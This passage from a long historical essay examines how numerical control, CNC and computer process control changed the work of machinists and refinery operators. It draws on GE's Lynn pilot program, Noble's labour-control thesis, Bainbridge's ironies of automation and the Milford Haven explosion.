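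The same override dial also let operators set the pace. At TRW in Cleveland, supervisors noticed that every override in the shop stood at 80 percent, on all shifts, so they programmed the feeds at 120 percent of what they wanted, which brought the actual rate back to 96 percent (0.8 × 1.2). At Brown and Sharpe, operators chose 70 percent and managers programmed 130, for an actual rate of 91 percent. This made the dial more necessary, because an operator who left it at 100 percent would now cut faster than the planners thought right. Hamilton Standard fitted switches that disconnected the dials without telling the operators, and a few firms locked the dials and accepted worse parts. But some of TRW's programmers wanted operators to be free to use the dials, so that they would stop bothering the programmers with small problems.

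### What managers thought they were buying

Most managers had hoped that N/C would let them depend less on operators. In a 1969 study of seven Midwestern shops, Earl Lundgren found that all intended to move as much planning as possible from the shop floor to the office. Some wanted a skilled operator to deal with bad castings or prove out a new tape, but most thought a semi-skilled one would do.

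The economist Michael Piore found a broader bias in a survey of eighteen plants and eleven corporate headquarters, published in 1968. His interviews, which Noble reports in a footnote, concerned manufacturing techniques in general. Almost all the manufacturing engineers he interviewed distrusted hourly workers and admitted replacing them with machines whenever they had the discretion. One said that if the comparison favoured labour but the costs were close, "I would mechanize anyway." Under the decision rule in the Background, this engineer put a small positive value on control, since he would act on it only when the costs were close. Such a preference could explain why many close decisions all favoured machines, but not why anyone would buy a machine that cost far more than the alternative.

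Managers could also overestimate the savings in good faith. In 1975 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that firms usually justified N/C by the direct labour it would save. Many valued each hour saved at a standard shop rate that included overheads as well as wages. In a hypothetical shop where an operator earned $5 an hour and the shop rate was $12, the firm would credit the machine with $12 for each hour saved, even if it still had to pay most of the $7 in overheads.

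Most firms outside aerospace did not buy numerical control (N/C). In 1973 fewer than one in a hundred American machine tools in use had it. The Numerical Control Society estimated in 1972 that half of the N/C machines in operation were disappointing the managers who had bought them. Managers were usually unwilling to pay as much as N/C cost to gain control over their machinists.

Managers who bought the machines differed in how they treated the operators. Brown and Sharpe tried to take decisions away from them but paid them at least as much as conventional machinists because, as one manager put it, "Small errors cost big bucks." The machinists' union studied 22 plants in 1969 and concluded that operators' grades and pay depended on the strength and negotiating skill of the local union. Cincinnati Milacron had no union, yet its managers cut direct labour by 20 to 25 percent with N/C and talked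 of turning management into a science. Their motive looks more managerial than anti-union. Even without a union, though, they faced a dispute over pace, since Milacron's operators also set their dials at 80 percent.

### General Electric at Lynn: the dispute over grades

Noble's fullest case is GE's River Works in Lynn, Massachusetts, which made aircraft engines and employed about ten thousand industrial workers. GE put N/C lathe operators in pay grade R-17, two grades below conventional lathe operators at R-19, though the two groups often made the same parts. It assumed that the program on the tape had replaced the operator's skill. The operators' union, Local 201 of the International Union of Electrical Workers, replied that operators still had to check dimensions during the cut, allow for worn tools and uneven metal, and catch programming errors. A new program had a more than 90 percent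 chance of containing an error.

The low pay grade made the machines perform worse. New employees took the R-17 jobs as a way into the plant and left for better pay as soon as they could, so few stayed long enough to learn the lathes. The programmers had little or no machining experience, repairers took a long time to find faults, and scrap and rework piled up. Unit managers quietly paid some operators above their grade to get more output.

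In December 1963 the operators filed a complaint asking for R-19. GE rejected it at every stage and would not go to arbitration. On 6 October 1964, after discovering that two operators were already getting R-19 "under the table", the others walked out. The stoppage lasted a week and eventually involved about six hundred people.

GE then offered R-19 if Local 201 would accept new rules on layoffs and transfers. Under the existing rules, a long-serving worker who lost a job could "bump" a junior worker out of another one, so GE might train an operator on several kinds of lathe and then lose him. The union regarded the proposal as an attack on seniority rights and refused. On 22 January 1965 it began a plant-wide strike that lasted 28 days. GE finally conceded R-19 in return for three months of talks about transfers. The members voted down the resulting proposal and kept the higher grade.

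The new grade did not end the trouble. Managers wanted each lathe to run under tape control for 80 percent of the working time and sent time-study men to check. Operators fooled them by running slow roughing cycles during finishing work, which could stretch a twenty-minute job to an hour and a half. Some told their supervisors, "If you treat us like button-pushers, we'll work like button-pushers." They stopped doing small tasks such as cleaning lint out of the tape reader, and some would not step in to prevent a crash.

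### Why an expensive machine needs a willing operator

This behaviour hurt GE more on an N/C lathe than it would have on a cheap one. If an operator costs w dollars an hour, the machine costs c dollars an hour whether or not it runs, and the machine cuts metal for a fraction u of the time, then each hour of cutting costs (w + c)/u dollars. A bonus equal to a fraction b of the operator's wage pays for itself once u rises by bw/(w + c) of its original value, and the required rise gets smaller as the machine gets more expensive.

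Suppose, with invented figures, that an operator earns $4 an hour plus a 10 percent bonus and has been keeping a lathe cutting half the time. On an old lathe that costs $2 an hour to own, the operator would have to raise the cutting time to 53.3 percent to cover the cost of the bonus. On an N/C lathe that costs $15 an hour, 51.1 percent would be enough. In 1968 GE had 52 N/C machines at Lynn, which had cost more than $5 million, and it planned to double the number.

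By the same arithmetic, an hour of deliberate delay costs the employer $6 on the old lathe and $19 on the new one, so operators gain bargaining power along with responsibility, and the employer has a reason to fear them. A firm could try to win their cooperation or to do without them, and GE tried both.

### The Pilot Program

In 1968 a team of GE managers studied the N/C lathes and blamed the poor results on how the company had designed the jobs. They wrote that the operators felt management treated them as immature and irresponsible people fit only to push buttons. The team proposed an experiment, the Pilot Program, which began that autumn on seven lathes with twenty-one volunteers and three leaders over three shifts. The group had no foreman. Its members would test and help correct new tapes, prepare their own tools, inspect first parts, diagnose faults and do some maintenance. They also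 got a 10 percent bonus, flexible lunch breaks and an hour and a half of paid overlap between shifts each week. GE was ending piecework for about 120 well-paid workers upstairs at the time and hoped the bonus would make that easier for Local 201 to accept.

When GE interviewed the participants in March 1969, one manager said that productivity and machine use had risen, while another said that machine use had not improved. Operators generally liked working without a foreman but suspected that the company only wanted to learn what they knew. Later that year, a national strike shut the group down for 101 days. Supervisors ran the lathes during the strike and left about $250,000 worth of parts that needed rework, which suggests that the machines still depended on their regular operators.

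In June 1970 GE let the operators schedule their own work, keep the time records and refuse bad parts from the previous department. Noble writes that output and machine use rose immediately and that losses fell, but he gives no figures. Austin De Groat, who managed the program and was its strongest defender within GE, wrote in early 1971 that it had made operators happier but not "significantly more productive." But the union soon quoted his own figures for 1970, which showed a net saving of $190,000. That spring GE extended the program to about sixty people, paying the original members a bonus of 16 percent and the newcomers 10 percent.

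R. D. Grimes, a vice president at General Motors, visited in June 1972 and was impressed. He reported better use of machines, less scrap and no grievances. But he noted that GE could not prove it had saved money, because it had kept no proper baseline and had since changed many of the parts. A month later GE told the union that labour costs, machine use and quality had not improved.

GE judged machine use by "tape time", the share of working time during which the tape controlled the lathe. This was a poor measure of what operators contributed. If a part needs 20 minutes of preparation and 40 minutes under the tape, tape time is 67 percent. If an operator improves the program so that the cut takes 30 minutes, each part takes 50 minutes instead of 60, but tape time falls to 60 percent. An operator who slowed the cut by turning down the feed dial would raise tape time. The union complained that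 the measure also did not account for short runs, new parts and poor scheduling, but it had no figures of its own.

In March 1974 one manager estimated that the program cost $800,000 a year, or more than $13,000 for each of the sixty operators. A 16 percent bonus would reach that amount only on pay above $80,000 a year, far more than a machinist earned in 1974. Most of the estimate must therefore have come from other costs, perhaps including output the manager thought GE had lost.

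GE announced that it would withdraw from the program, then agreed to continue it on a trial basis, on terms that removed most of what the operators valued. Foremen returned and took over assigning work, and lunch breaks went back to fixed times. Attendance and output got worse, and in September the operators walked out after GE transferred one of them over an alleged time-card violation. One morning a manager who disliked the state of the floor told everyone to shut down the machines and sweep, but he forgot to tell them when to stop, and they swept all day. GE gave notice in February 1975, and an agreement that took effect on 7 April ended the program and phased out the bonuses by 1979. According to Noble, machine use and quality then fell again.

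### Did GE give up money to keep control?

Noble concludes that GE put power ahead of profit. His best evidence is a May 1971 memorandum in which Don Sorenson, a manager at corporate headquarters, asked about the long-run effects of "delegating management responsibilities to hourly employees, especially in a unionized plant." Sorenson wrote the memorandum at the time and for colleagues, but he also asked whether GE was paying too much. Lynn's managers later told the union that the program threatened the company's rate structure, and union locals at other GE plants were becoming interested in it.

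Extending the 10 percent bonus from sixty people to all ten thousand workers at Lynn would have cost more than 160 times as much. GE could therefore have had a good financial reason to stop the program even if it was paying for itself in one building. Limiting what the union could demand elsewhere would still be a labour-control motive, but not necessarily one that sacrificed profit. Noble shows that control mattered to headquarters, but without a reliable figure for the program's benefits, he can't show that GE lost money by ending it.

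Noble also sided with labour, and he says in the preface to the 2011 edition that he meant the book as a contribution to the labour movement. Two academics in California wanted to study the program in 1975, but GE would not cooperate, so nobody tested his version against a full account from the company. He does report evidence that weakens his argument, such as De Groat's doubts about productivity and managers' complaints about attendance. The program is good proof that operators could schedule work, correct tapes and run their shifts without a foreman for several years, but we can't infer from it how many other firms had the same opportunity or would have gained by taking it.

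### A computer at the machine

In the 1970s, control makers began putting a small computer at the machine. With computer numerical control (CNC), the operator could store a program in the machine's memory, change it there and, on many models, write a new one. Someone making the stepped shaft from the Background could type in the starting diameter, the finished diameter and the length of the step, and the control would calculate the cutter's movements. If the tool chattered on the first shaft, the operator could change the feed in the program for the other ninety-nine. Glavin could have added the missing step to the program himself, instead of waiting two hours for a tape or putting in the step by hand on every run.

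CNC made programming cheaper, so shops could automate smaller batches. It also removed one of the best technical arguments for the programming office, because operators could now prepare ordinary work without a large computer. The office still had an advantage on complicated shapes, and its programmers could prepare the next job while the machine cut the current one.

Firms could just as easily use CNC to keep operators out. General Numeric, an American subsidiary of Siemens and the Japanese firm Fujitsu Fanuc, advertised programming at the machine to small shops and "better security" to large firms. Better security meant that managers could lock the operator out of the memory and send programs from a central computer. A 1982 advertisement offered a "Management-Run" grinder that a manager could control from an office terminal while the operator loaded and unloaded it. At one GE site, an operator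 caught with a key to the controls could lose his job immediately. A former Rolls-Royce manager doubted that such rules worked, because operators would always get at controls on the shop floor.

Foreign builders had sought ordinary machine shops as customers sooner than American builders had. In 1973 Fujitsu Fanuc produced more N/C machines for the commercial market than all American builders combined. Paul Stockmann of Pittler, a leading figure in German N/C, explained that German builders had no access to American military contracts or to APT, the programming language the Air Force had paid for. Their customers did not want a program that needed a large computer, so the builders developed simpler methods and cheaper machines. By 1978 the United States imported more machine tools than it exported, with a third of the imports from Japan and a fifth from West Germany. Military buying had created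 the American N/C industry, but it seems to have left American builders with products that small shops could not afford.

The gap continued into the 1980s. *Capitalizing on New Manufacturing Technologies* (Adler, 1991) cites figures of 40 percent for the numerically controlled share of machine tools in the United States, 49 percent in Germany and 67 percent in Japan. These must be shares of new machines rather than of all those in use, given how few American shops had N/C in 1973. Adler also compares flexible manufacturing systems, in which a computer coordinates several machines and the movement of parts between them. American firms took two and a half to three years and 25,000 hours of work to get one running, and typically made 10 different parts on it. Japanese firms took 15 to 21 months and 6,000 hours, and made 93.

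Adler blames an American style of management that discouraged people from changing equipment once the firm had installed it. Japanese workers made 2,472 suggestions a year for every 100 eligible employees, against 13 in the United States. This gap fits the view that firms gain by letting the people near a machine improve how it runs, but it is weak evidence for operator programming. Suggestion counts do not measure who wrote the programs, and Japan also had better schools and proportionately more engineers.

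### From single plants to surveys

In its 1984 case studies, OTA examined how shops used these machines when CNC was already common. Two researchers spent three to eight days at each of three large manufacturers and one day at each of seven small metalworking shops in New England. OTA chose leading users of automation and did not select interviewees at random, so the findings show what some firms did but not how common those practices were.

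None of the seven small shops had a union, but their owners still talked about depending on skilled workers. One said he used to spend half his life "begging somebody to stay", and his machinists would tell him they would not work Saturdays or nights. N/C let him employ less skilled people. The labour-control motive is hard to separate from the economic one here, because machinists who can refuse Saturday work are also in short supply. The owners also wanted more accurate cost estimates and delivery dates, a clear example of the managerial motive.

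Skilled machinists in these shops generally disliked N/C unless they took part in programming, while people with little experience of older machines preferred it. OTA suggested that operators program their own machines unless there was a technical reason not to, correct programs while they ran, and spend time in the programming office. At least one of the seven shops already did each of these things on a small scale. OTA thought these practices might raise productivity up to a point, beyond which giving operators more freedom would conflict with how the owners wanted to run their businesses.

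At the aircraft manufacturer OTA visited, programmers had taken over most of the planning, but operators still controlled speeds and feeds. Many operators were bored, and many wanted more training. One compared himself to a DC-3 pilot put in a 747 and told to ask the man in the next seat how it works. At the agricultural equipment maker, the designers of a flexible manufacturing system had tried to keep operator involvement to a minimum, but operators still had to step in, so their days alternated between boredom and pressure.

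Maryellen Kelley's "New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization" (*American Sociological Review*, 1990) used a national survey, which gave broader evidence than case studies could. It found that small plants belonging to small firms most often let operators program. A small firm may not have enough work for a full-time programmer, and its owner can see what is happening on the floor without a system of reports. A large firm can spread a programmer's salary over many machines and may need identical programs in several plants. Large plants are also more likely to have unions, so the pattern could partly reflect managers' efforts to control labour. But because size alone could explain the pattern, the survey cannot settle whether labour control played a part.

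Kelley's *Productivity and Information Technology* (1994) then examined which arrangement worked better, using survey data on machining at 584 establishments in 21 industries. Her model took account of the product, production scale, customisation, the plant's labour policies and whether it used programmable or conventional machines. Programmable machines gave a significant advantage, which grew with experience. Plants used them most efficiently when production workers did more of the programming and when each worker looked after more machines. Unionised plants were also significantly more efficient than non-union ones.

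This is the best evidence that keeping operators out was often a mistake, and it comes from far more plants than Noble or OTA studied. It also suggests that a firm could save labour and still use operators' judgement, since the efficient plants had fewer workers per machine and gave those workers more to do.

The result is still a comparison between plants that chose their own arrangements. A well-run plant may hire better machinists, train them properly and trust them with programming. Good management would then explain both the programming and the efficiency. Plants with simple parts may also find it easier to let operators write programs, and Kelley's controls for the product may not capture all of that difference. Unionised plants may have had an advantage because unions reduced turnover and so preserved experience, or because higher wages had driven the less efficient unionised plants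 out of business before the survey.

A better test would follow the same plants as they changed who wrote the programs. The episode at Ford's tool and die shop, where machinists wrote programs more cheaply than the office did, comes close, but it rests on one supervisor's account. Kelley's survey and the Ford episode have different weaknesses but support the same conclusion. It is reasonable to think that, at least for fairly simple work, many large firms kept programming in the office when operators could have done it more cheaply.

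### What CNC did to jobs

Letting operators program might improve the jobs that remained without preventing many job losses. In *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, a working paper first issued in 2022 and since revised, Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith estimate the effect of CNC on American industry from 1970 to 2010. They started with the types of machine tool each industry already used and measured how far each type later shifted to CNC. If lathes moved to CNC faster than presses, an industry that started with many lathes counts as more exposed than one that started with many presses. Simply comparing firms that bought CNC with firms that did not could mislead, since a firm might buy new machines because it was already growing. The method assumes that, without CNC, industries with many lathes would have developed much like the rest.

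In the revised version, more exposed industries raised their labour productivity and cut production employment. In the places most affected, workers moved from metal manufacturing into other kinds of manufacturing, and some went back to school. In the 2022 version, total employment rose because gains among college-educated workers more than made up for losses among the less educated. Both results can be true, since an industry can employ fewer machinists and more engineers and programmers. But someone who read only the 2022 abstract would get a much more favourable impression of what happened to machine operators.

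Boustan and colleagues also found that union members were shielded from the job losses. If employers bought CNC to get rid of union labour, they had little success. The result fits better with the machinists' union's 1969 finding that the same machines led to different grades and wages in different plants, depending on how well the local could bargain.

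## Refineries and chemical plants, 1950s to today: closed loops and the operator who stayed

By 1950, automatic controllers in oil refineries and chemical plants already made many of the small adjustments to valves and heaters. Operators mainly chose the temperatures, pressures and flows that the controllers maintained. Computers then began to make those choices too. According to Noble, computers that made their own adjustments controlled 70 or 80 percent of the operations in a modern plant at the end of the 1960s. American refineries employed far fewer production workers by then, but they still kept operators in the control room.

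### How a control loop works

Suppose a plant heats a liquid as it flows through a tank, and the liquid should leave at 80°C. That target is the set point. A thermometer measures the liquid's temperature as it leaves, and the error is the set point minus that measurement. A controller raises or lowers the heater's power to correct the error. The thermometer then measures the result, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this feedback control, and the whole circuit a control loop.

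A heater that must keep a tank at 80°C has to run at 60 percent if the liquid arrives at 20°C and each percent of power warms it by one degree. If the liquid starts arriving at 10°C, a simple controller might add 4 percent of power for every degree the tank is below 80°C. The tank then settles at 78°C, with the controller adding 8 percent and the heater running at 68. It can't reach 80°C, because there the power would drop back to 60 percent, and the colder liquid needs 70.

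Most controllers avoid this with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) formula:

u = b + P·e + I·∫e dt + D·de/dt

Here u is the heater power, b is its normal setting (60 percent) and e is the error. The proportional term, P·e, responds to the current error. The integral term adds up the error over time. It keeps growing while the tank is too cold, so it pushes the power up to 70 percent and keeps it there once the error is zero. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, so it adds heat early when the temperature is dropping quickly. An engineer tunes the controller by choosing P, I and D. If they are too high, the temperature overshoots the set point and swings back and forth around it.

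A refinery or chemical plant has between 500 and 5,000 such controllers, according to Desborough and Miller's *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*. They cite a survey of more than 11,000 controllers, 97 percent of which used the PID formula. An operator can change a controller's set point, or switch the controller to manual and set the valve or heater directly.

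The heater's controller compensated for the colder liquid even though nobody had foreseen it. An early numerically controlled lathe had feedback only on the tool's position, so a person had to deal with a hard bar. Process plants could automate more of their exceptions because their instruments measured the temperature or pressure being controlled.

### From printed advice to direct control

The first process computers read the plant's instruments, calculated better settings and printed them as "operator guides", which operators used to make the adjustments. This was open-loop control. In closed-loop control, the computer made the adjustments itself.

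According to *Taking a Look Back at Control* in The Chemical Engineer, an RW-300 computer went fully online at Texaco's refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, on 12 March 1959. It closed the loop on a polymerisation process, which uses a catalyst to join small molecules into larger ones. The computer ran only this process, although Noble writes that production at Port Arthur came under full computer control that year. *Industrial-Strength Computing*, from the Computer History Museum, reports that the system made the process more efficient and reduced the cost of replacing the catalyst. In 1960 Monsanto put an ammonia plant in Louisiana under computer control, and B. F. Goodrich did the same at a vinyl plastics plant in Kentucky. By 1964 oil refiners had about a hundred digital computers in operation or on order.

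In many of these systems, the computer only changed the set points of ordinary analog controllers, and those controllers kept adjusting the valves. *We've Heard of ROLMs; But What the Heck is a Dual-ROLM?* (2011) includes an engineer's recollection of feeling "a bit spooked" in a mill's control room on first seeing the controllers' knobs turn by themselves.

Direct digital control replaced the analog controllers with a computer that read each measurement, calculated the correction and sent it to the valve. In 1962 Monsanto tried this in an ethylene plant, and the British company ICI tried it in a soda ash plant. One computer now had to handle every loop in turn. Engineers broadly agreed that it should read a flow every second, a pressure every five seconds and a temperature every ten, so a plant with 200 loops needed about 150 readings a second. Computers of the early 1960s could manage that,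 but the systems were hard to adapt when a plant changed. In the 1970s companies began to design new plants to suit computer control.

### Why this industry closed its loops early

A refinery runs day and night and makes large quantities of a few products, so a small improvement in one setting keeps earning money. *How To Plan Computer Control* (Phister, January 1959), a guide written for a computer supplier, put the cost of a control system at $200,000 to $300,000. It advised companies to first find the process most likely to repay that sum, and to check after installation whether the predicted benefits had appeared.

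Suppose, using invented figures, that a $250,000 computer system has to pay for itself in five years, which means saving $50,000 a year. A unit that processes 10,000 barrels a day handles 3.65 million barrels a year, so the computer needs to save only about 1.4 cents a barrel. Cutting one operator's post would save about $25,000 a year, half the required amount, because filling a post around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks at $6,000 a year each. In the rule from the Background, the programming cost per part (F/n) is almost zero here because n is in the millions, but it could easily make a batch of 25 shafts too expensive to automate.

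Steadier control saves money by letting a plant run closer to its quality limits. Suppose customers will accept at most 1 percent of an impurity, and the level varies by 0.3 points either side of its target. The plant has to aim for 0.7 percent. If a better controller halves the variation, the plant can aim for 0.85 percent, which takes less steam because the product needs less purifying.

Some processes had also outgrown manual control. During the Second World War, American plants made synthetic rubber from butadiene, a process that required very close temperature control, and raised the output of high-octane aviation fuel from 30,000 barrels a day to nearly 500,000. Noble himself finds the early automation of continuous processes unsurprising, since they needed constant attention and produced enough to pay for expensive equipment.

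Computer control was started by a computer firm rather than by the process companies. According to *Measurement and Control Basics*, Ramo-Wooldridge had lost a competition to supply the Air Force with a computer for controlling aircraft in flight, so it repackaged the machine for industry as the RW-300. Military demand thus helped produce the technology, as it had with numerical control, but the firm still had to persuade process companies that the computer would pay for itself.

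Computer control did not always pay. Noble quotes two process engineers who warned in a trade journal that companies kept giving their computers extra tasks without checking the benefits. Vendors encouraged this by claiming that each addition would cost very little. Noble thinks engineers' enthusiasm for automatic control was a major reason it spread. If so, companies may have made some purchases that look uneconomic out of optimism rather than a wish to control operators.

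### Did refiners want fewer workers?

In a survey of refinery control that Noble quotes, the trade publication *Oil and Gas Journal* reported that "there are no benefits to be gained from labor-saving, at least now." It said early attempts to justify digital computers partly by cutting staff had nearly all been mistaken, because a plant that needed fewer operators would need at least that many more technical people.

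The journal's advice is fairly good evidence that wages were not the main argument for computers. Some managers must have hoped to save labour, since the journal reported mistaken attempts. The journal also had a reason to play down job losses in public, because refinery managers were urging one another to reassure the operator, who could "make or break the project." But it was advising managers on how to justify a purchase, so it had little reason to hide a saving from them.

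Refineries shed a large part of their workforce. Noble cites Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for production workers and total employment, and the difference between them is the number of other staff.

| US refinery employment | 1947 | 1957 | 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production workers | 113,800 | 112,500 | 81,900 |
| Other employees | 32,000 | 41,400 | 32,000 |
| Total | 145,800 | 153,900 | 113,900 |

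Production jobs hardly changed for ten years and then fell by 27 percent over the next seven. Noble attributes much of this fall to the new technology, and he cites a study of 1947–66 in which heavy capital spending was followed two years later by a fall in production jobs in three cases out of four. So investment in general probably reduced jobs. Computers can explain only part of the loss, because refineries had none in closed loop until 1959 and only about a hundred, counting those on order, by 1964.

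The occupations that suffered most support the same conclusion. They included operators, but also carpenters, painters, pipefitters and welders, whose work could not be done by a computer that adjusts set points. The union wanted limits on outside subcontracting, which suggests that contractors were taking over some of the maintenance. The number of non-production staff was the same in 1964 as in 1947, so if refineries did hire the extra technical people whom the *Oil and Gas Journal* expected, they cut about as many other office or supervisory jobs.

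Humble Oil's Baytown refinery in Texas employed 6,752 people in 1948 and 3,816 in 1962. A study of its displaced workers found that 38 percent became long-term unemployed. Black workers, women, and people under 22 or over 45 fared worst.

### Strikes that did not stop the plant

The Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers (OCAW), which represented most refinery workers, accepted the new technology but wanted to protect jobs and work rules. In 1959 it struck the American Oil Company over job security. The strike lasted half a year and failed because the union could not keep the plants shut. In August 1962 it struck Shell, but the company's Houston refinery kept running at nearly full capacity, and the union had to accept the loss of 433 jobs. Strikes at Gulf and Mobil also failed, again because supervisors could run the refineries by themselves. By contrast, when GE's supervisors took over the lathes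 at Lynn during a strike, a great many of the parts they made needed rework.

Noble quotes a description of the companies' "discovery" during the strikes that managers could run the plants without operators. If they learned this only then, they can't have bought the existing equipment for that purpose. Refiners had barely begun to install digital computers in 1959, so American Oil's supervisors must have relied mainly on older automatic controllers, and on the fact that a continuous plant needs few people while it runs steadily. The damage to the union's bargaining power therefore seems to have been unintended at first.

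A few years later, it would have been hard to call the weakening of the union unintended. In 1964 the *Oil and Gas Journal* reported that automation had "disarmed OCAW", which had not won a strike in years. According to Noble, supervisors and technicians also used the strikes to automate further while the operators were away. A refiner who bought a computer after 1962 knew that it might help in the next strike and may well have welcomed that. But Noble does not examine whether refiners bought more computers where the union was militant, or accepted lower returns there, so he does not show that they paid extra for this advantage. Since the computers could often cover their cost through higher output and lower fuel use, an employer could often weaken the union without losing money.

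### Computers that checked the operator

The managerial motive is easier to see, because engineers wrote it into the programs. The *Oil and Gas Journal* survey reported that any change an operator made had to pass "reasonableness tests". Supervisors set the limits in advance and stored them in the computer's memory, and the computer rejected any entry outside them.

On the heater, a limit of 100°C would catch an operator who typed 800 instead of 80. A limit of 82°C would also catch typing errors, but it would stop an experienced operator from running the tank at 85°C to deal with an unusual batch of raw material. So the same test can guard against errors or take decisions away from the operator, depending on how tightly supervisors set it. The survey praised the operator's "practical judgement" and favoured letting operators modify what the computer did. But it treated technical knowledge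 as coming from process engineers and mathematicians, so it assumed that supervisors would set the limits.

Some operators tried to outperform the computer. A control engineer recalled that they could run a process as well as it did if they paid close attention, but they could not keep this up for a whole shift without strain. They eventually stopped competing and looked for ways the computer could help them. Some plants built operators' ideas into the control program, much as record-playback would have stored a machinist's skill on tape.

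Closer control also left less room for mistakes. At a computer-controlled unit in Philadelphia that broke heavy oil into lighter products, engineers cut back the excess oxygen, spray water and other slack that operators had used to keep the process steady. The *Oil and Gas Journal* called this slack inefficient but admitted that removing it made safe operation much harder. Small upsets now reduced output, and large ones could be disastrous. The plant therefore relied more on its operators when something went wrong, even though it saved money in normal operation.

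### Bainbridge's ironies

In her classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a process can make the remaining human work harder and more important. Designers often want to remove operators because people are unreliable, she wrote, but designers' own errors are a major source of trouble in the plant. Designers also leave operators with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection for which nobody has planned much support.

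One of those tasks is to take over when automatic control fails, and people lose manual skills they do not practise. An experienced operator can move a process to a new temperature smoothly, with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. An expert who has spent years watching a computer run the process may have become something like a beginner again. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because something has usually gone wrong by then.

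Knowledge of the plant fades in a similar way. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching can't fully replace that experience. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, skills the next generation of operators would not have.

Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant has been doing. Operators of manually controlled plants arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a computer has had no chance to do this and must act on very little information.

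Operators also have trouble watching for rare faults. Laboratory studies had shown that when almost nothing happens on a display, even highly motivated people can keep watching it for only about half an hour. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice if the alarms fail. Managers sometimes made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without taking them in.

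Her objection to human checking would remain even if operators never got bored. A company installs a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and faster. The operator then can't check each decision in time and can judge only whether the overall result looks acceptable. It is hard to see why someone whose judgement was not good enough to make a decision should be trusted to approve it. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. On the heater, a slow leak of heat would not change the temperature at first, because the controller would keep adding power. The operator would see nothing unusual until the heater reached full power and the temperature began to fall.

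Bainbridge thought that people resented jobs in automated plants because the work was boring and carried great responsibility. At one plant, managers had to be there on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Workers whose jobs no longer required skill might also insist on high pay as the last sign of their former status. At GE's Lynn plant, though, operators who asked for higher pay could point to skilled work they were still doing.

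Bainbridge's remedies depended on the process. Where a plant can stop cheaply and safely, the control system should shut it down automatically. If a dangerous fault develops within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough, and if engineers can't make that response reliable, nobody should build the plant. In other cases, operators should control the process by hand for a short time on every shift or practise on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so training should teach general strategies. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get so little practice at work.

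The paper is a short review, and some of its evidence comes from laboratories and aircraft cockpits. It does not measure how often loss of skill causes accidents in chemical plants, or compare those accidents with the errors that automation prevents. Its argument is also weaker where automatic shutdown is cheap. But many plants are expensive to stop, and their operators may be reluctant to shut them down even when that is the safest choice.

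### The Milford Haven explosion

On 24 July 1994 an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the Health and Safety Executive's summary of the case, reports that a control valve was shut when the control system indicated it was open. The company had not adequately maintained the plant and its instruments, and it had modified the plant without assessing the consequences. The control-room screens gave operators no overview of the process, and so many alarms sounded that operators could not respond effectively. People in the plant also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

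HSE's full investigation found that the two operators faced 275 alarms in the eleven minutes before the explosion, or about one every two and a half seconds. Engineers call this an alarm flood. An alarm draws an operator's attention to one fault in an otherwise normal plant, but in a serious upset a single underlying cause can push hundreds of measurements out of their normal range. Milford Haven's operators had to look for that cause without a good overview and with a false reading from an important valve.

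Fewer alarms alone might not have prevented the explosion, given the state of the equipment. But the case supports Bainbridge's point that designers can't rely on operators to rescue a plant without giving them the means to do it. The decision to keep running matters too. A shutdown costs money immediately, while the danger is uncertain, so an operator with an override may still need to know that managers will support using it.

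A GE engineer quoted by Noble recalled that early computer systems raised alarms so often that operators disregarded them, including the important ones. Desborough and Miller blame the excess of alarms in later systems on how little it costs an engineer to add one. In 2026 the control-system supplier Emerson reported that it had helped Romania's largest refinery cut its alarms by more than 95 percent (*Emerson helps Romania's largest refinery reduce control system alarms by over 95%*, Hydrocarbon Processing). If operators lost no useful warnings, at least nineteen in twenty alarms had been unnecessary.

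### Controllers left in manual

Companies bought automatic controllers that their operators often did not use. Around 2000, Desborough and Miller of the control-system maker Honeywell classified the performance of 26,000 PID controllers. They classed 36 percent as "open loop", meaning that the controller was in manual or its output was stuck at a limit for more than 30 percent of the period studied. (The term can also describe a computer that advises an operator.) They rated only 32 percent acceptable or excellent.

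Some of the 36 percent were in their proper state, such as a controller that a plant uses only at start-up. But many were obsolete, or operators could not run them in automatic without upsetting the process. Among more advanced controllers, which coordinate many loops, as many as 30 percent were inoperative, and operators had restricted about the same number so tightly that they had little effect.

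Desborough and Miller describe a typical way for a controller to end up in manual, even when both operators act sensibly on what they know. A night operator retunes the controller to get the most output while the air is cool. The day operator, who has not heard about the change, is trying to save energy and gets repeated alarms. He switches the controller to manual, which stops the alarms but uses more energy and means he has to adjust it by hand for the rest of the shift.

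Nash (2020) examined data from 116 plants and found that 14 percent of controllers spent most of the time outside their normal mode, compared with an estimate of more than 30 percent in 1993. Nash is president of a company that sells controller-monitoring software, and the plants were its customers. Plants that pay to monitor their controllers probably look after them better than most, so the average across all plants may be higher. The 1993 estimate was one consultant's impression from his projects. Use of manual control has probably fallen, but these figures can't show by how much.

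Operators told Nash that they felt safer when they were in control. They tended to switch critical or dangerous loops to manual when a process was near a limit, or when the plant changed its rate of production and nobody adjusted the controllers to match. AIChE's *Troubleshooting Process Control Problems* advises engineers to look first for loops that are always in manual, because operators soon lose patience with controllers that work badly. In the mill whose knobs turned by themselves, people often ran the processes by hand and eventually used the computer for little more than collecting data.

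Operators seem to have used manual control mostly because the automatic controller did not work well enough, though the night-shift operators Bainbridge mentions may have been defending their skill or independence. Operators kept the final decision over many loops because managers needed someone who could take over from a bad controller. A firm that cared mainly about taking decisions away from operators would hardly have let a third of its controllers stand idle.

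### Reinforcement learning at a butadiene plant

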